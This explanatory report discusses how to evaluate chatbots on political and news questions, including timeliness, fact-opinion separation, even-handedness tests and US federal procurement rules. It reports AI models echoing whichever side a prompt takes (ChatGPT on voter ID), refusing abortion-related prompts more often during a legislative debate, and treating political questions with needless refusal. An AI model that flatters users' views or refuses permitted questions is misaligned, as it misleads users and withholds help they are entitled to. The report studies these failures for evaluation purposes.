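With Election Day on November 3, the Arizona deadline was Sunday, November 8. Under the old rule it would have been Tuesday, November 10, so a voter who trusted the outdated answer could have lost their vote. Every model except Gemini gave the outdated answer. The models' scores were also unusually close in Arizona, which de la Fuente and colleagues take as a sign that current information was hard to find. They advise election officials to look for old pages and PDFs on their own websites.

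The study did not separately grade whether models disclosed dates, but the researchers noticed that models often gave definite answers about recently changed rules without mentioning the change. A short warning would have prompted some voters to check. Because the researchers chose states for their changing rules and long-running disputes, outdated answers may be less common elsewhere.

This part of the study uses a conclusion standard, because the analysts compared each answer with one they believed to be correct. That does little harm here, since people who disagree about mail voting can still agree on the deadline. When a legislature changes a deadline, the new date becomes the correct answer. A rater may need a lawyer's help with a ruling under appeal, but doesn't need a view on whether mail voting is a good idea.

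### The origin of COVID-19

No official body can make it true that a virus came from an animal or a laboratory. A new official statement on the subject may reflect new evidence, a new reading of old evidence or a change of government, and the statements on COVID-19 point in different directions:

- In October 2021, four US intelligence agencies favored natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One favored a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence.
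- In January 2025, the CIA moved to a laboratory origin with low confidence, a label that suggests weak or contradictory evidence, according to Fortune (2025). It joined the FBI and the Department of Energy. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favored a natural origin, according to a memo obtained by a campaign group and described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.
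- In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that the available evidence best supports an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the records needed to assess one.
- In June 2026, ODNI referred to the virus's "lab-leak origins" as an established fact.

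A month later, Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), an NPR report, described virologists who study pandemic origins as much less divided than the intelligence agencies and as mostly favoring an animal origin.

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot in December 2026 where the virus came from. A rule that treats the latest official statement as the current answer works for a voting deadline, but here it would make a laboratory leak the correct answer, and a new administration could reverse that by publishing a new page. The correct answer would also depend on the country. In an April 2025 white paper, the Chinese government maintained that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad, a theory for which the WHO group found no new evidence. SourceBench's rules for rating web pages would have a similar effect, since they reward recent dates and government addresses.

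An evaluator could instead count a statement as an update only if it rests on new evidence. It is unclear whether the CIA's change would qualify. Fortune reports that it did not come from new intelligence, but according to the memo obtained by U.S. Right to Know, it came partly from a continuing review of new open-source information and talks with outside experts. The memo also mentions two agencies that changed their confidence because of "new reporting", but their names and reasons are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether those changes would count.

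People also disagree about what kind of evidence should count. The WHO group relied mainly on peer-reviewed research and searched government reports for anything new. It found nothing conclusive in the US reports it could read, and did not review the CIA's report because it was not public. Someone who suspects a leak could object that the best evidence of one would be in staff health records and safety audits, which China has refused to hand over. Someone who favors an animal origin could reply that missing records are not evidence of a leak, while peer-reviewed studies in 2022 and 2024 tied the early outbreak to a Wuhan market. In a 2023 report, the U.S. Intelligence Community attributed its agencies' disagreement largely to differences in how they weigh intelligence, scientific publications and the gaps in both. So an evaluator who decides which kinds of evidence count as an update is taking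 a position on much of what divides the experts.

A newly released document can also contain old analysis. The June 2026 release included a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that the laboratory argued the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities and research activities needed for a leak. The assessment was written two years before the market studies appeared, so it could not have taken them into account. An answer that mentions it should give the dates it was written and released.

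A more modest rule would require answers to report who changed position, when, with what confidence and for what stated reason. Both sides can accept that the CIA changed its assessment in January 2025, even if they disagree about whether it should have. Under this rule, an answer fails if it reports the 2021 assessments as current, or if it covers the June 2026 release but cites nothing on animal origin since 2020, since the evidence for both sides must be equally up to date.

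A rater still has to decide whose statements an answer must include. Most people outside China would probably excuse an answer for leaving out the frozen-food theory, which is a judgment about content. One member of the WHO group, Maria Guzman, objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory incident. Under the modest rule, the rater still has to judge part of the dispute, but doesn't have to decide where the virus came from.

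### Why evaluators need to repeat the test

A single round of questions shows whether answers were current that week, but not how long a model's answers take to reflect a change. Arizona moved its 2026 primary from August 4 to July 21 early in the year, and Muse Spark was still giving the old date in June. The other models may have started giving the new date within a day of the change or four months later. To measure the delay, an evaluator would have to ask the same question before and after the change and count the days until nearly all the answers gave the new date.

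Metaxa and Engler propose doing this kind of testing continuously in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Carnegie Endowment, August 2026). They give four reasons why occasional audits are not enough. Models change, as do the web pages they search, sometimes without announcement. Answers disappear, so researchers can't find out what a chatbot would have answered last month. Companies build models into products with their own filters and tools, which alter the answers. And chatbots increasingly tailor answers to what they remember about each user.

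*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, which sends models the same prompts every week. It draws on more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, the system recorded GPT-5 refusing prompts about abortion more often than usual. A week later the rate was back to normal. A single audit would have either made the model look unusually cautious or missed the episode, depending on the week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove what caused a change. AI Watchman measures refusals, not outdated answers, but the case for repeated testing is at least as strong for timeliness, because the correct answer can change as well as the model.

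Metaxa and Engler also recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives an outdated deadline 40% of the time, someone who asks once has a 60% chance of missing the error, while someone who asks 20 times will almost certainly see it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked each question only once, so small differences between the models it tested may be due to chance.

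This repetition costs money, so Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies for cheaper research access and foundations for shared infrastructure. The institute's figures suggest that the answers themselves are affordable. Answers to its ordinary questions cost an average of $0.175 each from GPT-5.5 and $0.017 from DeepSeek. Asking all 150 questions 20 times in both languages would cost about $1,050 a week for GPT-5.5 and $100 for DeepSeek.

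Grading would be harder. Six models would produce 36,000 answers a week, while the institute's seven analysts graded 1,800 in total. An LLM judge would have to do most of the grading, and its training data also has a cutoff date. Without a regularly updated answer key, it could mark a new deadline as a mistake because its training data contains the old one.

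## Separating fact from opinion

An answer can cite a page that contains its claim and still present one person's opinion as fact. In the EBU and BBC study, Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, and Copilot answered that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Copilot's source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, but the sentence did not identify the claim as a politician's opinion.

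Separating fact from opinion requires classifying each statement as a factual claim or an opinion, and attributing each opinion to whoever holds it. Copilot failed at both. A model can also classify an opinion correctly but attribute it to the wrong person, as ChatGPT did when the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked about Ukraine's minerals deal. ChatGPT presented "balanced and fair" as someone's opinion of the deal, but credited it to President Volodymyr Zelensky. The opinion was that of the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, as the cited article correctly reported.

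### Factual statements can be false

Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) calls a statement factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and an opinion if it rests on the values and beliefs of whoever makes it. A false statement can therefore be factual. *Fact-Opinion Differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) gives the example "2 + 2 = 22", which is factual because anyone can show it is wrong. The statements below come from the surveys in these two studies, some slightly shortened.

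| Statement | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | Factual, true | Records settle it |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Factual, false | Scientific evidence settles it |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | It depends on values |
| Voter fraud has undermined US election results | Borderline | People can disagree about what counts as "undermined" |
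| Extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism | Borderline | It is a prediction that current data can't settle |

In everyday speech a "fact" is something true, and people often confuse factual statements with true ones. Pew Research Center found that Americans overwhelmingly believe the statements they classify as factual, including the ones they classify wrongly. Mettler and Mondak explain why the confusion matters. Suppose someone claims that US unemployment is 10.5%, and a friend shows them the official figure of 3.7%. If the first person thinks the unemployment rate is a matter of opinion, they can agree to disagree and go on believing 10.5%. A chatbot that describes a 6,000-year-old Earth only as "the view of some people" encourages the same mistake.

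Claims about unsettled factual questions need attribution, just as opinions do. Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so an answer should attribute the CIA's low-confidence assessment to the CIA. But the answer would mislead readers if it treated the virus's origin as a matter of personal values.

### The results from 22 broadcasters

The journalists in the EBU and BBC study judged whether each answer clearly distinguished opinion from fact and attributed opinions accurately. They reported significant issues in 6% of answers and lesser issues in another 17%. Each of the four assistants had significant issues in 6% to 8% of its answers, and all four did better on this criterion than on accuracy.

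The journalists seem to have found this criterion harder to apply than accuracy. They chose "don't know" for 123 answers when grading fact and opinion, compared with 41 when grading accuracy.

The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers per language, so chance explains part of the range. If the underlying rate were the same everywhere, chance would put most broadcasters between about 2% and 11%, well short of 17%. As with the sourcing results, differences between languages or stricter grading in some newsrooms may explain the rest, even though all the newsrooms received the same definitions and examples and a central team checked the data.

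Each newsroom graded only the answers to its own prompts. If two newsrooms that work in the same language, such as ARD and ZDF in Germany, had also graded each other's answers, any difference in strictness would have shown up.

In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025. The report also mentions an impression that answers contained fewer opinionated conclusions. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two rounds tested different versions of the products and the second covered only 237 answers. Still, the results suggest developers can reduce this fault fairly quickly.

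The study graded editorialization separately. Journalists found significant issues with it in 6% of the 2,221 answers that used, or claimed to use, a broadcaster's content, and in 11% of Gemini's. ChatGPT, for example, called Donald Trump's methods of setting tariffs "simplistic" and "flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

### Can people tell the difference?

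If newsrooms drew the line in different places, ordinary readers probably do too. In 2018 Pew Research Center asked 5,035 US adults to tell five factual statements, all accurate, from five opinions. Most classified at least three of the five in each set correctly, only a little better than guessing. Supporters of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their side.

| Statement | Democrats who called it factual | Republicans who called it factual |
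|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in the United States (factual) | 89% | 63% |
| A $15 federal minimum wage is essential for the economy (opinion) | 37% | 17% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally are a very big problem (opinion) | 19% | 50% |

Mettler and Mondak gave the same ten statements and two new ones to 2,500 Americans in March 2019. Of these respondents, 45.7% did no better than chance. Only 26% recognized the claim about a young Earth as a factual statement. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others knew it was false but thought people who believe it are entitled to their opinion.

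They then divided each person's performance into three parts. On average, 26.9% was accuracy beyond what guessing would achieve, 28.5% was partisan error, and 44.6% was other error. Partisan error is the tendency to call your own side's statements facts and the other side's opinions. Someone guessing at random would average about 11% on each of the first two measures, so luck accounts for part of both.

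People who knew more about politics made fewer errors overall, but about as many partisan ones. People who rated their own party's politicians much more warmly than the other party's made more partisan errors, especially if they were Republicans. An evaluator who hires well-informed raters should get fewer mistakes overall, but not necessarily fewer partisan ones.

Some of the partisan gap may come from insincere answers. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), compare this to a restaurant review. A diner who had excellent food but terrible service, when asked only about the food, may rate it lower to complain about the service. Similarly, someone who dislikes a statement may call it an opinion just to show that they disagree.

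To test this, Graham and Yair ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. One group only classified statements, while a second group could express disagreement first by saying whether each statement was accurate or whether they agreed with it. The gap between political opponents was smaller in the second group in all four experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50% to 60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. By that estimate, a measured gap of 20 points between Americans would reflect a real one of about 13.

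The extra question did not make people more accurate, however. Some participants stopped giving partisan answers they knew were wrong, but others, who had been giving the right answer only because it suited their side, now got it wrong.

An evaluator could easily use this method by having raters record whether they agree with a claim before classifying it as fact or opinion. That should make conservative and progressive raters' classifications more alike, though probably no more accurate. Trained raters may do better than these participants, who were members of the public judging isolated sentences.

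### Tariffs and Viktor Orbán

Some cases from the EBU and BBC study are hard for even careful people to classify. When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated the tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, taking into account factors such as subsidies and taxes. Radio-Canada's evaluator objected that this was the White House's account and that several economists had refuted it.

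By Pew's definition this claim is factual, although the study presents it as opinion stated as fact. Anyone can compare the new US rates with the ones other countries charge. Copilot's mistake was to adopt one party's account of a disputed fact. Adding "according to the White House" would have corrected the attribution, but readers still wouldn't have learned that economists had refuted the account. To decide whether an answer needs such an objection, a rater has to judge how strong it is, which is a content judgment.

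All the broadcasters asked whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 40% of the answers. Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that critics, "including SVT", argued that Orbán's reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT objected that it had not criticized Orbán. Gemini had correctly presented the criticism as an opinion, but listed a news organization among the critics.

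Gemini made a similar mistake when it attributed to the Belgian broadcaster VRT the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia. VRT was quoting a financial economist, Tom Simonts. Raters can catch such errors, whatever their politics, by checking who is speaking in the source.

It is much harder to decide whether "Orbán is a dictator" is a factual claim. Gemini's response to SVT was that there was "no simple yes or no answer". Someone who thinks "dictator" is a technical description will find that response evasive if the evidence is clear, while someone who thinks the word is mainly a condemnation will find the response appropriate.

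### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Calling someone a dictator describes how they hold power and usually also condemns them for it. Philosophers call terms that both describe and evaluate thick, and other examples are "cruel", "generous" and "tactful". Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something but barely describe it. The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction in 1952. Williams argued that the facts limit when people can correctly apply a thick term, since not just any act is cruel, and that applying one tends to give people a reason to act.

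In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" to argue that facts and values are entangled. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticizing the teacher. But a historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked several rebellions is explaining why they happened, and other historians can check that explanation against the records. If Putnam is right, a rater who must label "the king was cruel" as either fact or opinion has no correct option.

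The usual reply is that the two parts can be separated. "The king was cruel" would then mean something like "the king tortured prisoners for minor offenses, and that was wrong". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls such views reductive. A chatbot could state the first part as fact and attribute the second to whoever holds it.

The evaluation in a thick term can change while the description stays the same, which is one reason to think the two are separable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers believe such a term can be positive in one context and negative in another. "Rude" is normally a criticism, but people might use it to praise a comedian.

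John McDowell challenged the reply with the disentangling argument. Suppose someone who sees nothing wrong with cruelty tries to learn the word "cruel" from examples. A surgeon is not cruel for causing pain, but a parent who ignores a child for weeks may be cruel without causing physical pain. Without understanding why people object to cruelty, the learner may be unable to predict which new cases the word covers. If so, no neutral description covers exactly the same acts as the word.

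A chatbot can leave out a loaded word and give readers the facts that lead people to use it. Those facts won't mean exactly the same as the word, but an evaluator doesn't need them to. In its answer about Orbán, Gemini referred to a Hungarian "slave law" without making clear whose phrase that was, but it also wrote that the law let employers require up to 400 hours of overtime a year and delay payment for three years. Readers can check those details and decide for themselves what to call the law.

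The same approach works less well for "dictator". A model that replaces the word with facts avoids judging what to call Orbán, but it still has to judge which facts matter enough to include. An answer that begins with his election victories will leave a different impression from one that begins with changes to the courts, and both may be accurate.

The word "positive" is easier to deal with. In an answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, ChatGPT used the phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change". NOS objected that "positive" is a values-based word, since some people may consider the same measures inadequate or harmful. The word describes almost nothing by itself. Naming the goal instead, as in "these measures bring the country closer to its emissions target", makes the claim factual, and even someone who dislikes the target can check it. Noticing the word is harder, because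 a rater who shares the goal may overlook it.

### Attributing every disputed statement

An evaluator could try to avoid classifying statements as fact or opinion by requiring answers to attribute every disputed statement. A rater can check whether a particular politician called Orbán a dictator without deciding what the word means or whether it fits.

If AI answers should attribute disputed statements to the people who make them, a rater has to decide which statements are disputed. "Scientists say the climate is warming" and "the climate is warming" may rest on the same evidence, but the first can make readers wonder whether there is serious disagreement. If any public disagreement were enough to require attribution, the Earth's age and Obama's birthplace would need it too, and any organized group could have a fact presented as a mere claim by disputing it. If only disagreement among informed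 people counted, the rater would have to decide who is informed. Attributing every statement would avoid this decision, but readers could no longer tell established facts from contested claims.

An answer can also attribute a finding accurately in several ways. Copilot told ZDF that, according to an analysis by ZDF's own news service, climate change had significantly increased the risk of forest fires in the Los Angeles area. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, but naming her might not be enough. "Barnes says" makes the finding look like one person's view if many other researchers agree, while "researchers say" exaggerates the support for it if few do. A rater has to know the research to choose between these phrases.

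Some attributions name a source without telling readers whose view it is. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for the claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists, among others. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A useful rule would require an AI to name the person or organization that holds the view, rather than the last source to repeat it.

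Even a correct label may not change how readers classify a statement. In a second part of its survey, Pew Research Center showed people eight other statements, usually attributed to *The New York Times*, Fox News or *USA Today*. The labels made no difference to how Democrats and Republicans classified opinions. For factual statements, only the Fox News label made a difference, with Republicans classifying 77% correctly and Democrats 69%. This is only indirect evidence about attribution in AI answers, because a news outlet can publish a claim without endorsing it. Naming the speaker, as in "Vondra, a politician, says", might help readers more than naming a newspaper.

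### Keeping the source's attributions

A narrower rule avoids many of these problems. If the cited source presents a claim as someone's view, the answer must attribute it to the same person or organization. A rater can apply this rule by comparing the two texts, without needing an opinion about NATO or climate change. The rule would have caught the errors involving Vondra, Svyrydenko, Simonts and Barnes. The check for editorialization similarly looks for judgments that an answer adds to its source. It caught "simplistic" and "flawed" without requiring anyone to decide whether Trump's method was either.

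Raters can probably apply this part of fact-opinion separation more neutrally than the others. Some cases would still be close. For example, a Spanish evaluator disputed that "lacks experience" was a fair paraphrase of "lacks preparation" in an answer about the French politician Jordan Bardella.

The rule's main weakness is that answers inherit their sources' choices about what to present as fact. If a newspaper prints a government's account of its tariffs as fact, a chatbot can repeat it as fact and pass. A model could even learn to use sources that attribute fewer claims, since they would give it fewer attributions to get wrong. The rule also doesn't cover answers without sources, so the rater has to classify the statements in them directly. That is easy for an election date or a sentence about what Congress should do, but for the word "dictator" or the White House's account of its tariffs,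 the rater has to judge the content.

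## Even-handedness and the question of what counts as contested

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the case for a carbon tax and gets nine hundred words, six studies and a confident conclusion. Another student asks it for the case against and gets three hundred words, two studies and a closing paragraph on why many economists disagree. In both answers, every link works, every study is recent, and every opinion is attributed by name. A rater could give either answer full marks on all four process standards, and would have to see both to notice that the chatbot had argued one side more fully.

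Evaluators add even-handedness to the four standards to catch this. They can check it without deciding whether carbon taxes are a good idea, but only if the two sides deserve equal treatment, and most of the difficulty is in deciding whether they do.

### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test sends a model the same request from two opposing sides and compares the answers.

1. The evaluator chooses a topic and two opposing positions on it.
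2. They write one request and change only the words that name the position, so "write an essay arguing that the US should admit more immigrants" becomes "fewer immigrants".
3. They send each version in a fresh conversation, so that neither answer can react to the other.
4. A rater, usually an LLM judge, reads the two answers together and compares their depth, their hedging and any refusals. The rater does not decide which essay is right.
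5. The evaluator repeats this for many topics and counts how often the answers differ, and in which direction. One lopsided pair may be chance, but chance won't explain it if the weaker essay nearly always argues for the same side.

Writing a fair pair takes some judgment about content. The opposite of "abortion should be illegal" could be "abortion should be legal in the first trimester" or "abortion should be legal until birth". An evaluator who pairs a mainstream position with a fringe one can make a fair model look biased.

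Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, ran a test of this kind on 11 models in 16 languages. In one pair, the first request was for a news article on climate change that supported environmental policies, and the second was for one that opposed them. An LLM judge read 12,318 pairs and decided whether the model had helped the supporting side more, the opposing side more, or both equally. It rated 14.5% as uneven. Results were least even on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models. Refusals don't explain this, because four models that almost never refused were also less even on these topics.

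The overall failure rate depends heavily on the judge. Three judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs as even, so the strictest failed about five times as many pairs as the most lenient. They agreed on which topics were worst. A single score therefore means little by itself, but scores can help compare topics, or models graded by the same judge.

In a separate measurement, Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral articles and measured where they fell between the model's own arguments for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, and the wording of individual requests mattered more than either. So an evaluator who tests one phrasing in English learns little about how the model treats the topic in general.

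### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests

Anthropic described its paired test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) and released the prompts and grading instructions. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that range from persuasive essays to jokes. A Claude model grades the answers on three criteria:

- Even-handedness: does the model give both requests equally helpful answers, with similar depth and evidence?
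- Opposing perspectives: does an answer acknowledge the other side through counterarguments or caveats?
- Refusals: does the model decline to help?

On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The gaps between the top four are too small to mean much. Scores for acknowledging opposing perspectives were far lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet apparently achieved much of its balance by arguing each side equally well in separate, one-sided answers, which may be what someone asking for a persuasive essay wants.

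OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question ranging from a charged liberal framing through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A model then grades each answer separately for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
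- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one perspective where several legitimate ones exist
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but that is a share of all responses, including recipes, homework and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often political answers are biased.

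Both companies have since replaced these models. Each also graded its own products with a test it designed, although Anthropic released its prompts, so critics can inspect the topics and run the test themselves.

### The voter ID pair

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which presents the company's test of how chatbots handle news, describes a pair of prompts about laws that require voters to show identification. One was "voter ID laws protect democracy" and the other was "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT changed its view to match the prompt. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with each framing without endorsing it, and Forum AI passed only those two.

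ChatGPT might well have passed a test that compared only depth, hedging and refusals, because agreeing with everyone treats both sides alike. To fail ChatGPT, Forum AI needed a further rule that a model should not endorse either claim. OpenAI's criterion about amplifying the user's slant would probably catch the same fault.

Whether endorsement is a fault depends on the request. A student preparing for a debate may want only the strongest case for one side. Someone who types a bare claim into a chatbot more likely wants to know whether it is true. If ChatGPT agrees with both a supporter and an opponent of voter ID, each will become more confident, at least one of them without good reason.

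Grok's failure is harder to establish. We would want a chatbot to give the same verdict under both framings if the claims were "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat". Forum AI can fault Grok only if voter ID is an open question. It considers voter ID "a highly contested issue", and most Americans who follow politics would probably agree, but this is a judgment about the topic that we can't get from the pair of answers.

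### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favors one of them. For example, if a model were asked for the evidence that vaccines cause autism and then for the evidence that they don't, it could write two equally long and confident essays. The pair would get a perfect score for even-handedness, but the first essay would badly mislead anyone who read it.

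News coverage of climate change is the best-known example. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of their sample, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. The reporters had followed a professional rule to hear both sides, but readers got a poor picture of what climate scientists thought.

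Chatbots can make the same mistake. Andy Hall, writing for Forum AI, complains that some models offer all sides of an issue so persistently that users may come away with no clear sense of what is going on.

The opposite mistake is to treat an open question as settled. A chatbot that did this with abortion would in effect tell a large share of its users that their moral convictions were wrong. An evaluator who counts more topics as contested makes this mistake less often and protects minority views, but also lets in more false balance. Counting fewer topics as contested has the reverse effect.

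The results on climate change from Amayuelas and colleagues are hard to interpret for this reason. The requests concerned environmental policies, which people can oppose without denying that the planet is warming, so the uneven pairs may show bias. But if some of the articles against these policies relied on doubts about the science, a careful model should have hedged those doubts, and the judge could have counted the extra hedging as unequal treatment.

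### Three ways to decide what is contested

An evaluator could count a question as contested only if experts disagree about it. This works well for the question of whether vaccines cause autism. It fails when experts treat a question as settled too early, as many did in 2020 when they dismissed the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. It also fails when experts agree about only part of a question. Most economists think that rent control reduces the supply of affordable housing, but a city deciding whether to keep it also has to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of people looking for a home, and economists have no special authority over that choice. For abortion, the evaluator would first have to decide whether the experts are doctors, philosophers or theologians.

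Another option is to count a question as open if the public is divided. This respects disagreements about values, but it counts how many people hold a belief and ignores their reasons. Even Barack Obama's birthplace would count as contested. The rule can also treat a question as settled when it should be open. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A chatbot following the rule then would have had little reason to present the case for such marriages.

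The evaluator could instead count a question as contested when elected parties disagree about it. Their positions are easy to look up, and no party with many voters would have its views left out. But parties sometimes agree on questions that deserve debate. In August 1964, Congress authorized military force in Vietnam by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Under this rule, a chatbot could have treated the decision as settled just before the United States escalated the war. Parties can also make a factual question count as contested by disputing it, for example by refusing to accept an election result. And since parties differ between countries, the same question might be contested in one and settled in another.

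Voter ID shows how far the three rules can diverge. In 2024 Gallup found that 84% of Americans favored requiring photo identification to vote, so the public is not very divided, but the parties in Congress are. *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, 2021) presents evidence that is awkward for both parties. It found that strict laws had no significant negative effect on turnout between 2008 and 2018 and no significant effect on fraud.

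That suggests splitting the question before testing for balance. Whether these laws reduce turnout is a factual question, and a model should report what the studies found even if one side dislikes it. How much inconvenience to voters is acceptable for the sake of public confidence in elections is a question of values, and a model should treat both sides of it alike. Splitting the question still requires a judgment about content, because someone has to decide when the research is strong enough to justify a firm answer. But that decision is narrower, and people can argue about it one claim at a time.

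An evaluator can also measure how much the choice of rule matters. They could publish the topic list, mark which topics each rule would include, and recalculate the scores under all three. If the same models score highest each time, the dispute over the rule makes little difference to the ranking. If the ranking changes, readers should know that it depends on a contested choice of rule.

### Approximating neutrality

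Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. They also reject the idea that a model can achieve it by taking centrist positions, because moderate views are political too. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and accept that each has drawbacks. The examples below apply these approaches to voter ID.

| Level | Technique | What it would mean for voter ID |
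|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Refusal | Decline to discuss the laws |
| | Avoidance | Give related facts, such as which states require ID |
| | Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view |
| | Output transparency | Take a side, but label the answer as biased |
| A whole system | Uniform neutrality | Give much the same answer regardless of background information about the user |
| | Reflective neutrality | Match each user with a model that shares their politics |
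| | System transparency | Disclose the system's overall bias |
| All AI systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offer users models with different views |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Refusal is fair and easy to understand, but it leaves users without help. Reasonable pluralism helps them more, although the answers can become long and confusing, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones. Reflective neutrality scores well on user agency and badly on fairness. ChatGPT's behavior on the voter ID pair loosely resembles it. However, ChatGPT was reacting to the wording of a prompt, and nobody had chosen a model to match their politics.

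Because the techniques work at different levels, a model can look neutral at one and biased at another, for example if it refuses only one side's requests. Paired prompts test for this, but they are much less useful for choosing among the eight techniques, a choice that Fisher and colleagues think depends on the context. They suggest, among other options, a fixed decision tree. Users could inspect it, but its designers' biases would affect where each question ends up.

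Reasonable pluralism requires deciding which views are reasonable, which again raises the question of what is contested. Still, evaluators who can't prove that a model is neutral can treat neutrality as a matter of degree and show, for example, that the model refuses conservatives and progressives at more similar rates than last year's model did.

### "Preventing Woke AI"

The US government has taken up these questions as a buyer of AI. When President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025, he said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself, the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully,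 prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

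The order gives three examples of biased AI, and each needs a different kind of test. One model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. This fails a paired-prompt test, which a rater can apply without taking a position on DEI. Another model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. A rater has to know history to notice this, but almost nobody disputes the facts. In the third example, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would presumably find that absurd, but calling it an error requires a moral judgment.

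The order's wording is not neutral. It describes DEI as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, includes under it the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, and names no right-wing dogma. Informed people disagree about whether systemic racism explains particular gaps between groups, so an agency that treated any use of the concept as a distortion would be judging answers by their conclusions.

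The order's implementation rules focus much more on process. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), specifications or evaluations. The White House also told the budget office not to be too prescriptive and to let vendors take different approaches.

### The budget office's memorandum

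The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI", so the wording of the neutrality principle no longer singles out one side.

Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may ask for more, including information about features that make a model cite its sources and the results of bias tests. OMB gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of such a test. It does not set a passing score or list the topics on which a model must be balanced. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

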